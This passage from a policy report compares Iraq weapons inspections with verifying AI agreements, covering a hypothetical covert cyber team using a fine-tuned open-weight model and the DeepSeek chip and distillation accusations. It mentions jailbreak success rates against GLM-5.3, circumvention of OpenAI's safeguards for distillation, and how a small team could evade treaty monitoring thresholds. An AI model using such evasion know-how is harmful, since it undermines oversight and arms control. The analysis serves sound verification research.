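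There is little evidence on whether the reforms made estimates more accurate. In November 2007 the agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, reversing their position of two years earlier. An IAEA assessment in 2015 broadly supported this judgment. The agencies showed that they could abandon an alarming conclusion, but they also had new intelligence on Iran, so the standards may explain only part of the reversal. Jervis wrote in 2010 that he saw no reason to believe intelligence failures had become less frequent. Outsiders can check whether a published estimate follows the rules, but most estimates stay secret, and it may take years to learn the truth about a hidden programme.

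## What a hidden AI capability would leave for inspectors to find

Suppose a state has promised not to build or use AI for offensive cyber operations, meaning breaking into other people's computer systems to steal information or cause damage. It may still use AI to defend its own systems. Eight employees at one of its ministries break the promise by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to copy. They fine-tune it for break-ins and run it on sixteen high-end chips in an ordinary government office. Inspectors then arrive with the powers UNSCOM had in Iraq, so they can enter any building, copy any document and question anyone.

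The example gives the inspectors more help than they could expect, because few states would accept such inspections voluntarily. No inspectorate has searched for a team like this, so the comparison with Iraq that follows is reasoning by analogy.

### How good a downloaded model is, and what it costs

The example matters because downloadable (open-weight) models are now only months, not years, behind the closed models that companies keep on their own servers. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

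The gap is somewhat wider for cyber work. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the best open-weight model on the cyber index of the research group Epoch AI. Its score matched what closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyber attacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer,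 and has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but Epoch AI's measurements also show a gap of only months.

Running such a model can be cheap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users, and the model turned them into working attacks. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. A well-defended government network would be a harder target, but even an attack that used a hundred times as much compute would cost less than the team's chips. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)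 in the United States (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

Fine-tuning would not take long either. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic needed for training at six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text. For a model with 50 billion weights and a billion tokens of new training text, that gives:

6 × 50 billion × 1 billion = 3 × 10²⁰ operations

Sixteen H100s running at about half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would finish in a little over five hours. If the team needed fifty attempts to get it right, the work would take eleven days. By comparison, Iraq's secret nuclear programme employed an estimated 27,000 people for years.

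### The evidence that worked in Iraq

| Evidence | Example from Iraq | Counterpart in the cyber case | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase records | Growth medium far beyond civilian needs | Chip purchases | Weak, because sixteen chips have many lawful uses |
| Suppliers' files | Orders that Iraq had denied | Cloud bills; contracts for data, tools and testing | Moderate, if the supplier is outside the state's control |
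| Building features | Tarmiya's power supply, Al Hakam's air filters | An office server room | Very weak |
| Samples | Traces of nerve agent on warhead fragments | Tests of the model | Weak, because permitted models have similar abilities |
| Documents | Progress report on an implosion bomb | Computer logs, task lists, budgets, messages | Strong, if they survive |
| Interviews | The import office's link to the military | Interviews with engineers, managers and clerks | Moderate, because few people know |
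| Informants | The engineer who explained the calutrons; Curveball | An employee who brings out files | Strong, if inspectors can check the story |
| Monitoring | Cameras and tagged equipment at declared plants | Sensors on declared chips | Weak for chips that nobody declared |

Purchase records are much weaker evidence in the cyber case. UNSCOM could show that Iraq had imported enough growth medium to supply its hospitals for almost two centuries, but sixteen chips are not excessive for a ministry that translates documents or looks for tax fraud.

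Inspectors could try to draw up a balance for the whole country. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, point out that a country has a finite amount of compute. The more of it inspectors can tie to lawful work, the less remains for anything else:

chips that could be in secret use = chips in the country − chips tied to lawful work

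UNSCOM's best balance accounted for 817 of 819 missiles, or 99.76 percent. If inspectors did equally well in a country with a million high-end chips, about 2,400 would be unaccounted for. That is far too few for a secret training run on 100,000 chips, so the balance would be good evidence against one. But 2,400 chips would be enough for 150 teams like the one in the example.

The building would reveal even less than the purchases. A huge power supply made inspectors suspicious of Tarmiya, but sixteen H100s use only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few electric ovens.

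Other suppliers might be more helpful. The team got its model free, so there is no invoice for it, but it may have paid for training data, specialist software, rented computers or outside testers. Those contracts could be more distinctive than an order for chips, just as the large drums of growth medium were distinctive in Iraq. In 1995 UNSCOM got some of its best evidence from European companies that opened their files. A foreign cloud company could also open its files, but a domestic one might have to protect the ministry.

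### Testing the model and the cover story

Nuclear inspectors can often settle a question with an instrument. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only one of them, and inspectors told them apart with a neutron detector. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable measurement, because researchers cannot yet examine a model's internal workings and reach a conclusion that all experts would accept.

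Inspectors could still test the ministry's model. They would find that it is good at breaking into computers, but so is the public model it came from. They could also compare its weights with the published file. A difference would prove that somebody had fine-tuned the model, which many organisations do for lawful reasons. It would be more suspicious if the ministry's version were much better at break-ins than the original, although defenders want the same skill to find weaknesses before attackers do.

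The inspectors would also depend on the ministry to give them the right file. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), lists this among the main difficulties of testing another country's models. A test can confirm that a declared model is harmless without revealing anything about an undeclared one, a limit that also applied to UNSCOM's samples from the VX burial pits.

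Inspectors may do better to test the ministry's explanation, as they did at Al Hakam, where the supposed pesticide did not kill pests. If the ministry says its team does defensive work, the team should have results to show. Anthropic's programme for defenders found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. A genuine defensive team could list the weaknesses it had found and when it reported them to the software's makers. The makers would have their own copies of those reports, which the ministry could not alter.

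If the team had worked for a year and reported no weaknesses, its cover story would look doubtful. A long list of reports would count in its favour, but less strongly, because the team could report some weaknesses and keep others for attacks.

### A copied file and its deletion

A material balance cannot show how many copies of the model exist, because copying a file uses nothing up. The ministry's team could have made ten copies without any supplier knowing, and inspectors who found three could not work out how many were missing.

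The missiles that Iraq secretly destroyed left engines that UNSCOM could dig up and count. A deleted file leaves at most some traces on the drive that held it, which might show that one copy is gone but can't show whether other copies exist elsewhere.

Supervised destruction would have spared Iraq and the inspectors much of their trouble over missiles, but it would help less here. Even if inspectors watched the team wipe every drive in the office, the team could download the public model again that evening. If it had kept its training data, it could repeat the fine-tuning within hours. Finding the last copy of the file is therefore less important than finding out what has happened to the people and the data.

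This also makes things difficult for an honest government. Suppose the state's leaders discover the ministry's team and order it to erase everything before the inspectors arrive. They have complied with the agreement but destroyed the logs that could have shown what the team did and when it stopped. Iraq's leaders put themselves in the same position in the summer of 1991. Preserving the logs would give inspectors an account they could check against other records, though it would not prove that no copy survived.

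### Logs, staff and informants

Computers record much of their own activity, so the team's work might leave a more detailed record than Iraq's weapons programmes did. Logs can show when someone trained a model, what instructions it received and which outside systems it contacted. Budgets, messages and task lists would help explain the work's purpose. Such records, if found intact, could be as decisive as the bomb-design report that inspectors found in Baghdad in 1991.

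The ministry could delete or falsify its records, so inspectors would want to compare them with records that others hold, such as phone companies' traffic data, cloud bills and the logs of systems that the cyber team attacked. Cross-checking worked in South Africa, but a small cyber team leaves fewer records than a nuclear programme. A false account would therefore be easier to keep consistent.

People who know about the team may be the best source. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, lists the staff who would know about different violations. Besides engineers, they include the officials who gave the order, finance and procurement clerks, and maintenance workers. The paper also counts the contributors named in the technical papers on several leading models. There were 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254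 for Google's Gemini.

The number matters a great deal. If each person who knows the secret has a 1 percent chance of revealing it, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each person who knows about a hidden project independently has a 1 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one of them does is about 99 percent for 500 people and 8 percent for eight. The 1 percent is invented, and in practice people influence each other, but a large project is clearly much harder to keep quiet. A ministry can also choose eight people for their loyalty more easily than 500.

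Informants have exposed programmes that inspectors missed or had no power to inspect. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five international arrangements and their failures. Defectors revealed that the Soviet Union had kept a secret biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty that had no inspections. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work, and IAEA inspections then confirmed violations.

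Curveball's case is a warning against trusting informants too readily. The CIA suspected that he had lied to get asylum, which is one of the incentives Baker and colleagues suggest offering whistleblowers, along with money and legal protection. They recognise that rewards could attract false allegations, and propose paying only after someone has independently confirmed the story. They also suggest that all relevant staff regularly visit an office the inspectors control, for the same length of time, so that their employer cannot tell who has talked.

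Because files are easy to copy and leak, an informant from the cyber team could bring inspectors a copy of the weapon, which few Iraqi defectors could do. But anyone can fine-tune a public model and claim that it came from a ministry, just as somebody forged the Niger documents, so the weights alone would be weak proof. They would be much stronger proof with logs that matched the ministry's purchases, working hours and known break-ins.

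### What the verification proposals would detect

The main proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on chips. Baker and colleagues explain that high-end chips are specialised and take up a lot of space, while data and algorithms take up very little, and electricity has too many other uses for inspectors to track it all. Scher and Thiergart add that the chip industry has few suppliers. They would track chips rather than search for secret data centres, partly because developers can train one model across several smaller sites.

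Baker and colleagues borrow the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. States would declare their large groups of chips and what they used them for. Inspectors would check that each declaration was true and the work permitted, that the declared chips had done nothing else, and that there were no large undeclared groups. Six layers of evidence could support these checks:

- security features built into the chips
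- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

Each layer could in principle detect a violation that the others missed. But the framework covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss smaller ones, and that these might still be dangerous. They expect power sensors to miss a small project because its power use would fall within the margin of error. They also think whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence would probably be unreliable when so few people need to be involved.

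The built-in security features and the devices that read data passing between chips might work even at a small scale, because they reveal in detail what a chip is doing. Engineers still have to solve serious technical problems before inspectors can rely on either. In the example, these tools would help only if the ministry's sixteen chips had them.

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The fine-tuning in the example takes 3 percent of 10²², so it would need neither approval nor monitoring. The draft would also ban groups of more than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites, but the ministry has exactly sixteen. The team could therefore break its government's promise about cyber operations while obeying the treaty's limits on chips and training.

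This is deliberate, because the draft aims to prevent AI far more capable than humans while leaving existing AI in use. It does try to restrict something small, the research that could lead to such AI, and for that it relies on interviews and whistleblowers as well as legal bans.

Running a model is even harder to verify than training one. Scher and Thiergart say it is difficult to monitor because inspectors would have to know about every copy of the model in use. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre, which inspectors could then watch closely. That might work for a closed model that nobody has stolen, but it cannot work for weights that anyone can download.

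Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. They assume that violators might spread a training run over many small sites, so their scheme would have to cover small data centres too. But they rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as limited even after five years of work.

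They also describe the underlying problem with the cyber promise, which is that a state cannot easily prove that it lacks a capability, or that no team in the country is doing a certain kind of work, though it can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it. Inspectors can examine the teams they know about, but to detect others they have to look for omissions and inconsistencies in what the state has declared.

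In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used a database at Uppsala University to study 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. They propose a similar arrangement for AI, with continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud use, and on-site inspections when something looks unusual.

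This would probably work better for a hidden data centre than for the ministry's team, whose power use and chip purchases look normal. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recognise part of the difficulty. They note that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyber weapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous.

That calls for expert inspectors, and UNSCOM's slow start on biological weapons suggests that expertise matters. Such experts would be hard to recruit. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

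*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failures in the strongest nuclear inspection systems, including the one governments adopted after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Baker draws lessons only for AI training that uses industrial numbers of chips, which gives inspectors something large to look for. At Tuwaitha, the IAEA inspected declared buildings while secret work went on in the next building, and an AI inspectorate that checked only declared data centres, however thoroughly, could miss hidden work in the same way.

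### Would a dangerous programme stay this small?

Eight people with a downloaded model might not pose much of a threat. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that the danger depends on the whole system, including the software around the model, its tools and how much it can do without human approval. Booz Allen sells cyber services to governments and has an interest in urging them to spend more, but the point is sensible. A state that wanted to disable another country's power grid would also need people to choose targets, study the equipment, keep access to it and decide when to strike.

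A larger group is easier to detect. If sixty people knew about the programme instead of eight, and each still had a 1 percent chance of revealing it, the chance of a leak would rise from 8 to 45 percent. The programme would also create more records over time. Downloadable models improve every few months and defenders repair weaknesses, so the team would keep needing new models, data and tests.

Using the capability would create evidence outside the state's control, on the victims' computers. Iraq's hidden programmes offered inspectors nothing like this in the 1990s, because Iraq was not using the weapons. If each operation had a 5 percent chance of giving the team away, fifty operations would give it away with a probability of:

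1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent

This again assumes that the chances are independent, though a careful team would learn from its mistakes. Even so, a state that attacks often takes a much greater risk than one that attacks once.

Booz Allen mentions reports from August 2026 that suspected Chinese state hackers had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. The hackers' identity was only suspected, and Harack and colleagues note that victims of cyber attacks generally cannot reliably establish who attacked them. The growing number of attacks and discovered weaknesses makes this harder. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October", and regards it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. With so much activity, signs that an attacker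 used AI do little to identify the attacker.

The argument from scale has other weaknesses. Many states already have cyber units with staff, secret budgets and lists of targets, and such a unit may need few new people or purchases to add a downloaded model to its tools. An informant or a break-in might reveal that the unit exists, which other governments probably already knew, without showing that it uses AI. A promise to give up certain attacks would be easier to check than a promise to carry them out without AI, because inspectors would not have to find out which tools the attacker had used.

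AI may also reduce the number of people who know about a violation. Baker and colleagues expect this to weaken whistleblower programmes and interviews as models take over more of the engineering. They suggest that states could require these models to refuse to help with violations and to report them. They acknowledge that people who control a model's weights can remove that behaviour, although those people might become informants.

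The most difficult case is a state that prepares the capability and saves it for a war. Until then it carries out no attacks, so there are no victims to investigate. It can keep the team small and update the model only a few times a year. A search of such a state that finds nothing should barely change an observer's mind, much as sixteen weeks of inspections could not rule out a hidden flask of anthrax.

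Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can keep any particular AI capability out of reach indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They would use it mainly to monitor the most advanced models, so that defenders can prepare before others obtain the same abilities. In cyber work, defenders would have about six or seven months, based on the present gap between closed and downloadable models.

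## Accusing a state of hiding AI capabilities

Since 2025, American officials have accused DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, of concealing which chips it uses and how it trains its models. The dispute was still unresolved in late 2026. It differs from the Iraqi case because DeepSeek is a company, and the rules it allegedly broke are American export controls and American firms' terms of use, not an agreement China has signed. No inspectors had the right to visit its data centres, so nobody could check the accusations on site.

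### The charge about chips

The nearest thing to a declaration was DeepSeek's research paper on V3, a model it released in December 2024. CSIS's *DeepSeek*, from a Washington think tank, notes that the company reported 2,788,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, a weakened version of the H100, at an estimated cost of $5.576 million. This covered only the final training run and left out hundreds of earlier experiments. DeepSeek said it had used 2,048 chips, so the run would have taken about eight weeks:

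2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,361 hours, or 57 days

In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on China challenged this picture in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which said the company's model "appears to be powered by" advanced American chips. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the committee said DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia processors, a figure from the analytics firm SemiAnalysis, and thought it might have evaded export controls to get them. Even if that number is right, it does not contradict the paper, because a company can own 60,000 chips and use 2,048 of them for one run. DeepSeek had also never promised to declare all its chips.

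In December, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* made a more specific charge. It cited six unnamed people who said DeepSeek had several thousand smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia's newest chips, which the United States does not allow into China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* describes an alleged scheme in which shell companies equipped data centres in Southeast Asia, contractors inspected them for compliance with export rules, and smugglers then took the servers apart and carried them into China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom datacenters" and found the idea far-fetched, but that it pursued every tip.

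In February 2026 an unnamed senior American official made a similar claim in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official said DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew. DeepSeek did not respond, Nvidia declined to comment, and the Chinese embassy criticised export controls in general. The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove any technical signs of the chips. Someone who expects this will not change their mind if no signs are found, just as people who believed Iraq's concealment was perfect did not change theirs when inspectors found no weapons.

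Some signs of the chip used to train a model can survive in its weights. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* presented the first technical evidence, drawn entirely from weights that DeepSeek and other companies had released. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) explains the method. Before training starts, software fills the model with random-looking numbers, and the chip splits this job among threads that run in parallel. An H800 uses 270,336 threads and a Blackwell uses 303,104 or 311,296, so the same numbers end up in different places. Training overwrites most of them, but a few weights, such as those for words the model never saw, barely change. The researchers searched for the chip layout that best reproduced these weights.

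V3 matched the older generation of chips, which includes the H800, while both versions of V4, released in April 2026, matched Blackwells. The method was also correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The only alternative the researchers could find was a specially configured AMD chip. They ruled it out for the smaller version of V4 by checking 377 values that differ between the two makers' chips. The model matched Nvidia's chip on 363 and AMD's on none.

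This is strong evidence that somebody created V4's starting weights on Blackwells. Unemployment Labs acknowledges that it does not show where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke export rules. DeepSeek could also have started the model on one set of chips and trained it on another. It could realistically have rented chips abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot in July of using banned chips, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

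The fingerprint therefore supports the official's claim about Blackwells but not the claim about Inner Mongolia. It cannot settle the older dispute over V3 either, because H800s and the more tightly restricted H100s leave the same pattern.

### The charge about copying

The other accusation is that DeepSeek built its models partly by distillation, which means training a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models, but DeepSeek allegedly distilled American ones without permission. OpenAI testified to the House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, according to CTech. DeepSeek has said that V3 learned from text collected on the web and that it did not intentionally use data generated by OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*.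 The web contains a lot of text written by OpenAI's models, so a resemblance between the two companies' models would not prove deliberate copying.

Records of who used the American models would be better evidence. According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Those totals combine all three companies, so they do not show DeepSeek's share. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, made a similar accusation against Chinese companies in April.

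The most detailed official account was a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies, which the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency published on 8 September. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the advisory listed the models each company had targeted and the methods used, such as pooled accounts and resellers that hide who the customer is. The agencies linked DeepSeek's campaign to V3 and to R1, its reasoning model. But some of the American models listed as DeepSeek's targets, such as GPT-5, came out months after the first versions of V3 and R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions.

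The agencies added that all this had happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AFP's *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026). SecureWorld notes that they presented no direct evidence that the state had organised it. In July, China had accused American companies of training on Chinese models' outputs.

OpenAI and Anthropic are well placed to notice somebody sending their models huge numbers of questions, and their records may be accurate. But both companies compete with DeepSeek, and outsiders cannot examine the records. Even complete records would not show how much of DeepSeek's progress came from copying and how much from its own engineering.

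### How the wording hardened

The House committee's report called unlawful distillation "highly likely", but the press release issued the same day, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), presented it as fact. In January 2026 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to the commerce secretary that DeepSeek "steals intellectual property" and runs on restricted chips, and cited the 2025 report as his source. The letter also drew on newly obtained Nvidia records, but these showed Nvidia helping DeepSeek to use H800s efficiently. The records' figure of 2.788 million GPU hours matches the one in DeepSeek's own paper and may have been copied from it.

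Diplomacy also influenced how the government responded to the accusations. *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List* (Morales, 2026) says the White House held off putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist that June, reportedly to avoid raising tensions with China. The company's absence from the list therefore doesn't show that officials doubted the accusations. An analyst quoted by ASIS International said such beliefs shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

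### Why most alarms can be false

Inspectors working under an AI agreement would have better access than DeepSeek's accusers, but they would also have to deal with many more suspicions. Suppose they monitor 100 data centres, two of which are violating the agreement. Their test catches 90 percent of violators and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. On average it produces:

true alarms: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8

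false alarms: 98 × 0.05 = 4.9

share of alarms that are true: 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 4.9) ≈ 27%

Nearly three in four alarms are false because honest sites greatly outnumber violators. If 20 of the 100 sites were violating, about 82 percent of the same test's alarms would be correct.

Now add a second check with the same error rates, whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first.

| When inspectors raise an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true | Violators missed |
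|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags the site | 1.80 | 4.90 | 27% | 0.20 |
| Both checks flag it | 1.62 | 0.25 | 87% | 0.38 |
| Either check flags it | 1.98 | 9.56 | 17% | 0.02 |

Requiring both checks to indicate a violation removes 95 percent of the false alarms but nearly doubles the number of violators missed. Inspectors could limit both errors by opening a confidential inquiry when one check indicates a violation and accusing a state only when both do.

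The improvement depends on the checks being independent. If both checks react to the same lawful but unusual work, the second might flag half of the honest sites that the first flagged. About 2.45 false alarms would then remain, and only 40 percent of alarms would be true. If the second check repeats the first, as when several intelligence services relied on Curveball, the share of true alarms stays at 27 percent.

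The fingerprint in DeepSeek's weights was a useful second check because it did not depend on what anyone had told a journalist or an official. Another check could use the tool described in Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, which estimates which country a chip is in. It could help detect servers moved after an inspection, but it is optional, so a smuggler could leave it switched off.

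### Who can demand an inspection

A challenge inspection is one that a party to an agreement requests at another party's site. Scher and colleagues include such inspections in their draft treaty to find hidden chips. UN inspectors reached the warehouse in Curveball's story only after Powell's speech. A government with the right to demand an inspection could have tested the story before making it public.

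States may be reluctant to use their right to demand an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that formal challenge inspections have not been used against violators backed by a great power. In AI, the suspect may well be a great power itself. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns in computing should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. An automatic trigger would have helped the IAEA before 1991, when it feared that demanding a special inspection would cause a crisis.

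But automatic triggers would send inspectors mostly to innocent sites, as the calculation shows. That is tolerable if the visits are routine and nobody treats them as a sign of guilt. Publishing the trigger threshold would also let a violator stay just below it, while keeping it secret would leave an honest state unable to tell whether the inspectors are applying it fairly.

Either kind of inspection could expose trade and military secrets. A data centre may hold model weights, customers' data and defence work, and states will remember that American intelligence used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the analysis on small groups of chips that both sides have secured, so that sensitive data need not leave those chips. Much of this technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against people trying to defeat it.

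A state might therefore refuse an inspection for honest reasons. Baker and colleagues mention that an agreement could presume that a refusal indicates a real violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or could treat the refusal itself as a procedural violation. Iraq's experience suggests the second option is better, because it penalises obstruction without concluding that the state has what inspectors were looking for. A guilty state might accept a small penalty for refusing, so the penalty would have to grow until the state let the inspectors in.

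Arguments about access also give a violator time to hide or destroy evidence. Iraq used such a delay to move its calutrons in 1991, and an AI team could wipe its drives in minutes. An agreement could require the state to preserve its logs and equipment as soon as it receives a request, before anyone debates whether inspectors may see them. Destroying them would then be a violation even if nobody could prove what they had contained. Inspectors would still have to trust the state to obey, unless some of the logs were already stored elsewhere.

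### Who judges the evidence

Scher and colleagues propose that a shared technical body coordinate verification, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a permanent inspectorate modelled on the one for chemical weapons. They argue that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. In their data, treaties with many parties used inspectors from an institution 47 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for treaties between two states.

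Iraq offers some support for requiring accusers to show their evidence to a technical body before going public. The American embassy in Rome received the Niger documents almost four months before the IAEA, which soon recognised them as forgeries. Such a rule would have caught the error earlier. However, the IAEA's judgement did not prevent the war, and a technical body for AI might have even less influence, because the draft treaty puts a council led by the United States and China in charge, and either country might block action against itself.

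The United States and China would each be unlikely to rely on a shared body alone, so the draft also supports separate verification by each country. Some Cold War treaties set a precedent by banning interference with the other side's satellites and other means of surveillance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues counted ten such clauses, all in treaties between two states, and suggest including one in an AI treaty with many parties.

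Separate assessments reduce errors only if they use separate evidence, which allied intelligence services often lacked on Iraq. Governments could tell the technical body which of their evidence came from an ally, even if they kept the source's identity secret. Intelligence agencies would resist, since this disclosure alone can help the accused state identify a source. But without it, outsiders would have no way to check the accusation, as with the one about Inner Mongolia.

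### Protecting people who come forward

Baker and colleagues propose narrow, non-public whistleblower programmes. A narrow programme would cover violations of the agreement but not a company's other secrets. Keeping reports confidential would protect the source and give inspectors time to check the story before it became an accusation. Iraqi scientists had little such protection, and most of the people UNMOVIC approached refused private interviews.

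The drawback is that a state cannot answer a charge it has not seen. Inspectors could describe the allegation without naming the source, but in a team of eight people the details might identify that person anyway. In that case, inspectors might have to look for other evidence first and accept the delay.

The American advisory on distillation recommends that AI companies give suspected copiers worse answers without telling them, so that the copiers do not change their methods. SecureWorld warns that companies could mistake a large legitimate customer for a copier. Such a customer might never learn it was suspected, and so could not clear its name. An AI agreement that let states secretly punish each other on suspicion would leave false accusations uncorrected.

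### Stating confidence and recording dissent

An AI agreement could require any government that makes a formal accusation to state how confident it is and how good its sources are, as American intelligence agencies already must. It could also require the government to publish any dissent by its own specialists. The public American estimate of 2002 left out the Energy Department's objections about Iraq's aluminium tubes.

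For DeepSeek, such a statement might express high confidence that V4's starting weights came from Blackwell chips, less confidence that the training also ran on them, and no confidence about where the chips were unless the government could offer further evidence. Readers could then see that the fingerprint did not confirm the whole accusation.

The accused state would certainly quote any published dissent in its own defence, and governments might respond by keeping sceptics out of the assessment. A dissent can also be wrong. But publishing it would show inspectors what to test next, such as whether Iraq's aluminium tubes fitted a rocket.

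### Making it safe to correct a declaration

An AI agreement could make confession less frightening than it was for Iraq's leaders by setting a lower penalty in advance for states that correct their own declarations.

Suppose a state has hidden a data centre and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that inspectors will find it. If discovery would cost it 100, in whatever units it uses to measure harm, then staying silent has an expected cost of:

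0.20 × 100 = 20

Suppose a state hiding a violation faces a penalty of 100 if it is caught, and the chance of discovery is 20 percent. Its expected penalty for silence is 20, so it gains by confessing only if the penalty for confessing is less than 20. If that penalty is 60, the state will keep quiet, even though 60 is much less than the full penalty. Better detection makes confession more attractive. If the chance of discovery rose to 70 percent, the expected penalty for silence would be 70, and the state would do better to confess.

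If the penalty after a confession is too low, a state could cheat and plan to confess only if inspectors came close to finding out. The agreement could offer the full reduction only to a state that confesses before inspectors first ask about the site. Iraq's July 1995 admission would not have qualified, because UNSCOM had published its evidence in April. A smaller reduction for later confessions would still give a state under suspicion some reason to tell the truth.

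The agreement would also have to say what happens to the rest of a declaration after part of it is corrected. If a state has lied, inspectors would be right to recheck related claims. But they could list in advance which claims they will reopen and what evidence would settle each one. UNMOVIC made such a list for Iraq in March 2003, too late to make much difference.
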